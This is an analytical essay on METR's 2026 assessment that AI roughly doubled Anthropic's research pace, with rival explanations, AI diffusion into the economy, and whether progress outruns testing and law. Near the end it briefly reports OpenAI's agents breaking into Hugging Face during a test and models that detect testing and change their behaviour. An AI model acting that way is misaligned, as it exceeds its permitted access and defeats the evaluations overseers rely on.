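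People also tend to report larger gains when asked about speed than when asked about value. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, while the estimates for the value of the work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. People use agents for many things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an extra chart or a small convenience tool. The time saved looks large because these would have taken hours by hand, but they weren't worth those hours. METR found tentative reasons to doubt even the lower figures. When asked the same question about different dates, respondents estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

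METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of such data. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but thought the survey provided little support for it. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. The company was using weak survey data to argue that AI's effect was small, so such surveys have problems besides exaggeration by enthusiastic staff.

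The earlier fourfold estimate can be read in more than one way. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a strict reading, in which Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do everything four times as fast, including meetings, reading and thinking. Redwood Research thought such a gain very unlikely, and said that it would radically shorten its timelines if it came to believe in one.

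Records of finished work avoid some of these problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so this does not mean they did eight times as much research. But Kwa (2026) found that if each line is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output under all the standard economic models he tried. That condition is hard to check, since agents can easily write long code that nobody needs. Kwa presents the result as his own opinion and says that some of his METR colleagues disagree.

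In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's result to argue that the true gain may not be far from the twelvefold gain that staff reported. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see its unredacted version. She reasons backwards in three steps from the doubling of overall progress.

1. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve by more than twice the old rate to double the total. When algorithms account for a share s of progress, their rate has to rise by a factor of 1 + 1/s, which is 3 if s is a half and 2.5 if it is two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up AI caused.
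2. Better algorithms in turn require both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the necessary gain may be about tenfold.

She explains that a tenfold gain in this sense is much more valuable than ten times as many staff, because it is as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes for everyone else.

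The agreement between ten and twelve is weak support for the argument, because the calculation is very sensitive to labour's share of research effort. If labour accounts for 70% and experiments for 30%, the 4-to-9-fold range in the middle step becomes 2.7 to 4.8. With the shares reversed, it becomes 10 to 39. Almost any poll result between 3 and 40 would have matched some reasonable version of the argument. The argument does show that a large gain for individual researchers is compatible with only a doubling for the company, so the staff reports don't contradict METR's result.

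### A larger model, or a permanent change of pace

If Anthropic trained one unusually large model in early 2026, its scores could have jumped once and then risen at the old rate. A straight line fitted to the whole year would then show a faster rate of growth, even though there was only a single jump. Toby Ord is among those who favour this explanation. Claude Mythos Preview reportedly cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous best model, which suggests that it was about five times as large. A company can bring progress forward by spending more on one training run, but it can't make its models five times larger every few months.

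dprkay tested several versions of this idea on METR's graph. A jump at Mythos fitted the scores well, but only if growth afterwards was also faster, at 1.63 times the earlier slope. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to make use of Mythos gave 1.69 times. Both figures lie inside METR's interval, so the graph alone cannot determine how much of the year's gain was a jump.

A forecast depends heavily on how much of the recent gain came from a one-time jump and how much from a steeper slope. Suppose Anthropic gained 29 points in the year to October 2026, compared with 15 in an ordinary year, and Mythos arrived halfway through. If the slope was 15 points a year before Mythos and 1.63 times that afterwards, steady growth explains about 20 of the 29 points and the jump explains the other nine. The next year would then bring about 24 points, assuming no further jump. If the slope did not change,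 the jump would have to be 14 points, almost a year's normal progress in a single model, and the next year would bring only 15 points on the same assumption.

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from training compute growing faster than before. But dprkay points out that, even if this is right, much of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.7 could still have come from its larger size. This would be the case if Mythos Preview was on the same trend in training compute as Opus 4.5 and 4.6, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it. METR saw the compute figures, so it could probably settle this, but the public can't.

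The choice of models can also make the acceleration look larger. When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the recent slope for the remaining, smaller models rose to almost 35 points a year, steeper than the slope for Mythos models alone. This is probably because Anthropic used Mythos to help train the smaller models, which then caught up with it. The two slopes can't both continue for long, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. Part of any company's recent slope may be a temporary gain of this kind.

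### Catching up with OpenAI

Anthropic could also have grown unusually fast because it started from behind. Epoch AI's table of record scores on its own index, the ECI, shows that every record from August 2025 to April 2026 belonged to OpenAI or Google DeepMind:

| Date | Model | Record ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
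| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

The record was 147.5 in June 2025 and rose by 15 points over the next year, about the same rate as in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's own line rose nearly twice as fast over a similar period, if AECI and ECI points are comparable. A company can improve faster than the industry by adopting methods its rivals already use, but only until it catches up with them. Claude Fable 5 took the record in June, although its lead over GPT-5.5 Pro was much smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

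If Anthropic had only been catching up, its growth should have slowed from about June. Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training after that and still followed the steeper line. This is the best reply to the objection, but it rests on three models and about four months, and nobody outside OpenAI and Google knows what their unreleased models would have scored.

The blogger nostalgebraist has a more specific version, in which Anthropic's break came from training models to reason, a gain OpenAI had already made in 2024. Epoch AI's data give this some support. Growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, roughly when companies began to focus on reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's estimate for Anthropic a year and a half later is the same, a factor of 1.9. If nostalgebraist is right, AI's help with research isn't needed to explain the break, because a company learning to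 use a known method would produce the same acceleration.

A late start doesn't fit well with Anthropic's earlier pace. If the company had missed the reasoning gain until October 2025, it should have been improving at the industry's pre-2024 rate of 7 or 8 points a year. But it was improving by about 15 points a year, the same as the industry after the gain. Anthropic had also released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. A late start could still explain part of the break if the company kept finding ways to improve reasoning training, or if an AECI point represents less improvement than an ECI point.

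Even if nostalgebraist is right, progress need not slow down again. The industry kept growing at the faster rate for more than two years after April 2024. But there would be much less reason to expect the pace to keep rising, because Anthropic would have gained a useful method without better AI having sped up research.

Epoch AI's comparison of several measures also suggests that training methods influence where progress speeds up. It found acceleration on three measures around the time reasoning models arrived, but none on an index built from WeirdML V2. That test allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on working under those limits. Epoch AI could also have missed a change on this index, because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. If training methods had the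 same effect at Anthropic, AI could be speeding up the company's progress on well-specified tasks without helping much with the work its researchers find hardest.

### Hiring, spending and other inputs

Of the 11 researchers whom METR quotes, one named hiring as the main factor and another ranked it among the top two. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year. But hiring could explain an acceleration only if it sped up, since growth at a steady rate was already contributing to the old pace. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains METR's similar argument that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

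The economists Imas and Garicano also point to spending and other inputs. This objection is hard to separate from METR's conclusion, because using AI in research is itself a form of spending. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but agents that help researchers also use compute while they run. dprkay estimates from a graph published by OpenAI that usage by researchers at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to about $7,500 a day. At that pace, it would reach $240,000 a day within six months. The real cost may be a tenth of these amounts, since companies don't pay the prices they charge customers, but it would reach the same amounts after three or four more doublings.

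Suppose AI caused all of Anthropic's acceleration, half by the company running far more agents and half by the agents being better. The first half would stop growing once the company ran short of chips. The assessment would still be right that AI caused the acceleration, but a forecaster who attributed all of it to feedback from better models would expect too much further acceleration. Data on research output per dollar of agent use would show how large each part is. METR had access to Anthropic's spending on agents, but such a breakdown is not public.

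### Evidence that the public cannot check

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

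*Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for the redactions. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

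The public can examine METR's claim that scores have risen faster, at least from the graph, and dprkay's alternative fits show that people can disagree with METR about it productively. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's claims that AI caused 80% of the acceleration and that there are no bottlenecks, so these are the opinions of well-placed experts and not findings that others can reproduce.

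thezvi reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public one. That may be so, since METR's staff became much more convinced of the acceleration after seeing it. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit them together. At least one redaction conceals an argument on the other side. dprkay found that one researcher's preferred explanation was a factor other than AI, and that Anthropic had removed its name.

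METR's judgment is more credible because it accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models, and because its staff had not expected the conclusion it reached. Anthropic had incentives both for and against reporting rapid progress. It was about to offer its shares to the public, and rapid progress may appeal to investors, but passing its own safety threshold would commit it to further precautions. The evidence would be stronger if a second group with the same access and different prior views reached a similar estimate. thezvi supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full version.

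### Anthropic's own statements

Anthropic had committed to watching for this kind of acceleration, and the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 defined a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than to compute or other inputs. Rodriguez says that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

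Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR saw, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

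The estimate of 1.97 is below two, but it is too uncertain to show that the true factor is also below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. It also judged that the public version of Anthropic's report understated the acceleration overall.

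On 17 September, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index does not measure how fast the research goes, and handing a quarter of the work to AI could speed it up very little if the remaining work is what limits the pace.

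In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released five days later, Anthropic estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times. Later estimates were 1.7, in the Haiku 5.5 card, and 1.9, from METR. These estimates don't by themselves show that research sped up between September and November. They rise over time, but the later ones are based on more models, and all of them are consistent with a true value of about 1.8.

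In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. By one account, it told investors in a later filing that it had done so. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Her reading is reasonable, especially as the policy also counts progress that the company only expects, but others are possible. METR's estimate is centred almost exactly on the threshold. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.7 rather than 2. The policy also requires the fastest sustained rate as a baseline, and Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may not be that rate if it was unusually slow.

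On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands relative to the policy. To resolve the disagreement, the company would need to state which period it uses as the baseline and how it separates AI's contribution from that of other factors.

### From a doubling to superintelligence

METR's assessment changed forecasts because the acceleration could feed on itself. Cotra calls the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, within a year, much sooner than most outside researchers, including the AI Futures Project, had projected. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's best-known member, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027.

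A simple version of the compounding argument assumes that the rate of progress doubles between October 2025 and October 2026, and that every doubling of the rate takes the same amount of progress. Because progress is faster each time, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. After the first 12-month doubling, the rate would double again in six months, reaching four times its October 2025 level in April 2027, then in three months, then in six weeks. All the doublings after the first fit into 12 months, so the formula gives unlimited progress by October 2027. No real process would get that far, but if superintelligence requires only a few decades of progress at the October 2025 rate, it would arrive shortly before that date.

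Other curves pass through the same two points:

| Course of the rate after October 2026 | Rate in October 2027 | Progress in that year, in years at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 2 | 2 |
| Rises by the same amount each year | 3 | 2.5 |
| Doubles every year | 4 | 2.9 |
| Each doubling takes half as long as the last | unlimited | unlimited |

METR fitted one constant slope to the whole year after October 2025, so its graph is equally compatible with a rate that rose all year and one that stepped up at the start and stayed there. Even measurements of the rate at two separate moments could not show whether its trend curves. METR mentions signs that some growth rates rose further in recent months, and dprkay suspects that the acceleration was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and only recently reached 2. Either would suggest that the acceleration is continuing, but the public data are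 too noisy to confirm it.

The date also depends heavily on the size of the acceleration. In the compounding version, if the rate in October 2026 is R times the old one, unlimited progress comes 1/(R − 1) years later. That is one year if R is 2, six months if R is 3, and more than three years if R is 1.3. METR would not have been surprised by an R of either 1.3 or 3. With a jump at Mythos and a slope of 1.63 afterwards, the wait is about 19 months. If only AI's own contribution compounds, a factor of 1.7 gives about 17 months.

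The formula also leaves out Cotra's third step, in which the easy ideas run out. The economists' feedback models, with a return to research close to 1, leave open whether AI labour grows quickly enough to make up for this. A doubled rate is evidence that AI's contribution is large, which makes strong feedback more likely, but a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can also double the rate and then raise it no further.

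Extrapolations of the R&D Automation Index have a similar weakness. Based on Anthropic's data, Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, expects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research could be close to fully automated by the end of that year. A straight line through the February and August shares reaches half of the work in February 2027 and all of it in early 2028. An S-curve through the same figures reaches half in October 2026 and 90% by February 2027. Todd's dates fall between the two. However, the easiest work to hand over probably went first, so the last part could take far longer than either curve implies.

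Repeating METR's assessment in April 2027 would be informative even if the new estimate were no more precise. By then, the rate would be about four times the old one under the compounding argument, and twice the old one if there had only been a lasting step up. An interval as wide as METR's latest, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8 around an estimate of 1.9, would be narrow enough to tell those apart, but not to distinguish a constant rate from one that had risen to 2.5.

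## How quickly new abilities change the world outside the laboratory

Even if Anthropic has doubled its pace of progress, hospitals, law firms and factories won't necessarily change any faster. A new ability usually goes through several stages before it affects people outside the laboratory, and the speed of most of these stages depends on how quickly people and organisations change.

### Four stages with different speeds

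In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk on his work with Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described four stages, adapting an older theory of how innovations spread. Researchers create an ability, companies build it into products, people start using the products, and institutions reorganise around it. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of a language model, a legal research tool built on it, and the law firms that adopt the tool. In the last stage, the firms might train junior lawyers differently, or courts might change their rules.

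Each stage has its own obstacles. Researchers need chips and ideas, while a product has to be reliable and easy to use. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically, and the use of reasoning models rose dramatically. Institutions can take much longer to change. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the problems this causes are obvious.

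An AI company can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of existing users overnight. In the 1990s, people who wanted the internet needed a computer and a connection, and many waited years for prices to fall. Narayanan and Kapoor think faster access has only slightly sped up diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, because people who have access to an ability may not use it for anything important.

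The effect of faster laboratory progress on the outside world depends on whether the later stages delay change or limit its pace. If every ability takes eight years to spread, doubling the pace of progress in the laboratory will double the pace of change outside it eight years later. If organisations can absorb only so much change each year, faster progress just adds to a backlog of unused abilities.

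### The argument of "AI as Normal Technology"

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects, but over decades. They start from the premise that AI helps or harms people when it is deployed, not when it is developed, so the speed of deployment matters more than the speed of research.

Their next premise is that the need for safety slows deployment wherever mistakes can have serious consequences. Prospect cites their study of hospital trials in which AI systems meant to predict conditions such as sepsis often failed in real use. A hospital that knows this will test the next system for longer, even if it does well on a benchmark.

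They also argue that developers have to learn from use. Self-driving cars have taken far longer than expected because they encounter so many unusual situations. Developers can find many of these only by putting some cars on the road, fixing the faults that appear, and then adding more. Faster computers speed up only part of this process.

Organisations then have to change how they work, and some changes require several organisations to coordinate or a legislature to act. Narayanan and Kapoor add that earlier technologies have already sped up much of the work that is easy to speed up, so the parts AI can do are often not the ones that limit the overall pace. In law and science, competition can also cancel the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write more documents, neither gets an advantage and the judge has more to read.

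The last premise is that better AI can't remove these limits, because they lie outside the AI system. If all the premises are correct, AI can improve very fast on tests while the economy changes slowly.

This argument does not depend on AI progress slowing down. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and they told readers disappointed by GPT-5 that a weak release was no reason to agree with them. By the same reasoning, the rise on METR's chart does not count against their view. When asked what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be much like 2025.

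The essay's weakest claim is that better AI can't remove the limits on adoption. A more reliable agent needs less checking, and one that can find its way around a company's files and messages may fit into the existing organisation much as a new employee does. Some limits would remain, since a law requiring a doctor's signature would delay a perfect system as much as a poor one. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. Slow adoption of today's agents is therefore limited evidence about how quickly firms would adopt much better ones.

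In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because improving an AI system's design doesn't remove the obstacles outside it. They conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. According to O'Reilly, Narayanan has since said that it too would follow the usual patterns of diffusion.

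They also think that people can predict AI's abilities better than its effects. Their example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast in 2021 what AI would be like by 2026. They call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but he has conceded that his predictions about society were mostly wrong even in direction.

### How many firms use AI, and how much

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. About 18% said yes in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. If the share kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would double in 28 months. If it followed an S-curve towards 100%, it would reach half of all firms around the end of 2029. In the eight months between the two surveys, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow almost fivefold.

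The survey counts a corner shop and a large bank as one firm each, so the share of people who work at a firm that uses AI is probably higher than the share of firms that use it. The survey also can't distinguish a firm where one employee uses a chatbot from one that has given a whole department's work to agents.

For *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey asked companies about their use of AI and its results. The share reporting any effect on earnings had not grown since the year before. These answers depend on managers' judgment, and effects could have grown at companies that already had some without changing the share. Still, if agents were already transforming business broadly, more companies should have noticed an effect.

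Individuals have taken up AI faster than firms, but they may use it only a little. Narayanan cited estimates that 40% of US adults used generative AI, while it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but this included uses such as transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. All these figures predate today's agents, so they are better evidence of how people adopt AI than of how much they use it now.

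### More code, but not much more software

New abilities should spread fastest in software, where agents are most capable and many people already use them. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, from 2022 to 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a worse comparison because many were privately using AI too.

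The next table compares the estimated output of developers who adopted all the available tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, with that of developers without these tools.

| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
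| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still do much of the later work, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, meaning that more of one can hardly make up for a lack of the other. If X is the amount of AI output entering a stage, H is human effort and both have equal weight, the standard formula for the stage's output is

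(½ X⁻³ + ½ H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The power of −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If X and H both start at 1 and H stays there, doubling X raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited increase in X could raise it by only 26%.

Companies can loosen this limit by reorganising. H. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports Demirer's advice to make teams smaller and move people to the later steps of the work. Reorganisation is the slowest of the four stages, but AI may also take over some of those later steps.

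The 30% increase in releases also leaves out the most autonomous agents. Eastwood explains that the researchers didn't calculate an effect for them because these agents can't release software directly. The increase combines about 10% from autocomplete with 20% from agents that work alongside the programmer. If companies let agents release software on their own, the result could be quite different.

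Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces and found a sharp rise in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, a milder one in Google Play and little change on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover the good ones. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

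### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employment can change before a firm reorganises, because an employer who expects AI to do junior work can stop hiring juniors. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for such effects in records from the payroll company ADP. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees each month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do or help with.

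They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks.

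Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates when the first version of the study came out in 2025. That explanation has weakened because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. The gap also remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, but it shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and other studies cited by SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, found similar effects on hiring in the US and the UK from 2022 onwards. AI alone can't easily explain effects that started so early.

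If AI is the main cause, its effect on hiring has grown steadily rather than exponentially. The hiring gap grew by an average of 5.6 percentage points a year from November 2022 to July 2025, when it reached 15%. It then widened to 19% by June 2026, a rate of about 4.4 points a year. There was no visible jump in the gap even though the best public agents' time horizons grew more than fivefold between August 2025 and March 2026.

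### The growth in users and revenue

People who think AI is spreading unusually fast often point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of these were curious early users, and that a year later the number had only doubled. They also object to popular comparisons with services such as Facebook, which was useful only once other people joined, and Netflix, which charged a subscription.

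Revenue is stronger evidence of use, because customers seldom keep paying for something they don't use. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, and The Business Times reported in August 2026 that it had passed $40 billion. Reuters reported the same month that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Their combined revenue is still only about 0.1% of the world's output, but as Todd's figures showed, the total has been growing several-fold each year.

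Revenue can grow this quickly while the number of firms using AI rises slowly if existing customers spend much more. An agent that works for hours uses far more computing than a chatbot answering a question, so a software company can multiply its bill without adding users, which would leave the Census figure unchanged. A larger bill also does not mean an equally large gain in output, as the difference between lines of code and releases suggests. The revenue figures are good evidence that some customers, especially in software, have changed how they work very quickly, but weak evidence that the rest of the economy has.

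### Effects that don't need wide adoption

An AI developer can skip most of the usual delays when it uses its own models, because its researchers can start using a new model as soon as training finishes, without waiting for a finished product or a customer's approval. Anthropic appears to have sped up its research in this way while most US firms still reported no use of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that faster research only produces new abilities sooner, and that those abilities still face the usual obstacles outside the company. This is a good reply about hospitals and law firms, but it doesn't apply to abilities that can have large effects without being widely adopted.

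In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal. He agreed that its effects on jobs had so far been slow, since US unemployment was below 5% and economic growth was average, but he was far more worried about hacking and biological weapons. In their reply in *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. Their optimism about defending against attacks therefore rests on a separate argument, that defenders can benefit from new abilities at least as much as attackers.

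Kapoor and Narayanan use the history of software security as an example. For years, automated programs have found software flaws better than unaided people, and many of these programs are free to download. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan also say that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks, and that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones.

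To defend itself, a hospital has to find money, choose a tool, train its staff and install fixes, while an attacker may need only access to a model. Slow adoption gives workers and regulators more time to prepare for economic changes, but in security it can prolong the period when attackers have new abilities that many defenders lack.

An agent can do harm before it becomes a product. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. Such incidents don't fit the premise that risks arise when AI is deployed and not when it is developed, unless running an agent with a possible route to the internet counts as deployment. If it does, the safeguards Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as giving a system access only to what it needs, have to be in place before testing begins.

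Slow adoption delays changes that need many people to cooperate, such as higher output across the economy, new medical practice or the replacement of whole occupations. Time horizons alone can't predict when these will happen. Hiring can react sooner, because an employer can leave a post empty without redesigning the work. Slow adoption does little to delay AI research inside the companies that build the models, attacks by people who already have access to a capable model, or accidents during testing. These become possible as soon as the ability exists or an attacker gets access to it, so faster progress in the laboratory leaves less time to prepare.

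## When progress is too fast for testing, security and law

Progress is hard to manage when AI abilities change substantially within the time people need to notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out. Whether a given pace is too fast therefore depends on how long the response takes. An engineer can repair a faulty safeguard in a week, before AI abilities have changed much, but a parliament may need years to pass a law.

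### Response time in doublings

Suppose noticing a problem takes t₁ months, agreeing on a response takes t₂ and carrying it out takes t₃. If agents' time horizons double every d months, they grow during the response by a factor of

2^((t₁ + t₂ + t₃)/d)

The table compares the long-run doubling time of seven months with the 3.6 months that press accounts report for METR's November 2026 update.

| Response time | Growth at 7 months per doubling | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling |
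|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.05 times | 1.1 times |
| Three months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| One year | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| Two years | 11 times | about 100 times |

A government that takes three months to notice a problem, 18 months to pass a law and another three months to start enforcing it needs two years in total. If agents could complete eight-hour tasks at the start, they would complete tasks of about 86 hours by the end at the slower pace. At the faster pace, they would complete tasks of about 800 hours, or nearly five months of work.

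A change in agents' abilities matters if it makes the planned response unsuitable. If the length of tasks agents can complete doubles from two hours to four, a law may remain as useful as before. A smaller increase could matter more if it lets agents complete a cyberattack they had always failed at before. The number of doublings therefore indicates how much abilities could change during a response, but not whether the change matters.

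The European Union's AI Act shows how long a response can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, without rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Legislators added such rules during negotiations and agreed on a text in December 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The Commission could enforce those duties only from August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. Horizons doubled nearly eight times between GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested five months before enforcement began.

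The AI Act covers a wide range of products in 27 countries, so a narrower law could pass much faster. But the 32 months between the Act's political agreement and its enforcement are alone longer than the whole response in the example above. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

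Voluntary agreements can be much quicker. On 29 September 2026, US President Donald Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, 17 days after Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. The accord is not legally enforceable, according to NDTV Profit. Amodei wants companies to set standards together while governments work on laws, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

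### Why a hundredfold horizon is not a hundredfold danger

Suppose an agent's 50% horizon grows from one hour to 100 hours and its success follows METR's logistic curve with a slope b of 0.6. The next table shows its chance of completing a harmful task, by how long the task would take a person.

| Human time for the task | Chance with a 1-hour horizon | Chance with a 100-hour horizon | Increase |
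|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 98% | 2-fold |
| 40 hours | 4% | 69% | 17-fold |
| 4,000 hours | 0.08% | 4% | 52-fold |

On this curve, a hundredfold increase in the horizon can raise the chance of success at most 54-fold. The increase has little effect on the chance of success at short harmful tasks, because agents could already do many of them.

The danger also depends on how often someone attempts a harmful task, whether agents attempt such tasks without instructions, and how good the defences are. With ten times as many attempts at the 40-hour task, the expected number of successes would rise about 170-fold. If defenders fixed the weakness the attack relied on, that number would fall to zero. A forecast of danger therefore needs separate evidence on each factor.

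### The case for concern

One concern is that AI agents may improve faster than they can be tested. METR took six months to publish results on longer tasks after warning that its test suite had reached its 16-hour limit. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they more than triple in that time. The *International AI Safety Report*, which is backed by 30 countries, first appeared in January 2025. Bengio and colleagues published an interim update that October because they thought a yearly report could not keep up. According to the update, the best models' success rate at exploiting real software flaws on the first attempt rose from below 10% to almost 30% during 2025.

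Better tests may not be enough, because some models can tell when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Bengio and colleagues also report that three developers added safeguards against biological and other weapons to new models in 2025. The developers could neither show that the models were dangerous nor rule it out. If tests can't settle such a question, a developer must either take precautions that may be unnecessary or risk going without ones it needs.

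Evaluators also have less and less time to check each model. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, roughly one every six weeks. If evaluators needed two months for each, they would still be working on one model when the next was ready. Several teams could work in parallel, but Anthropic might still use a model to build its successor before anyone had finished checking it.

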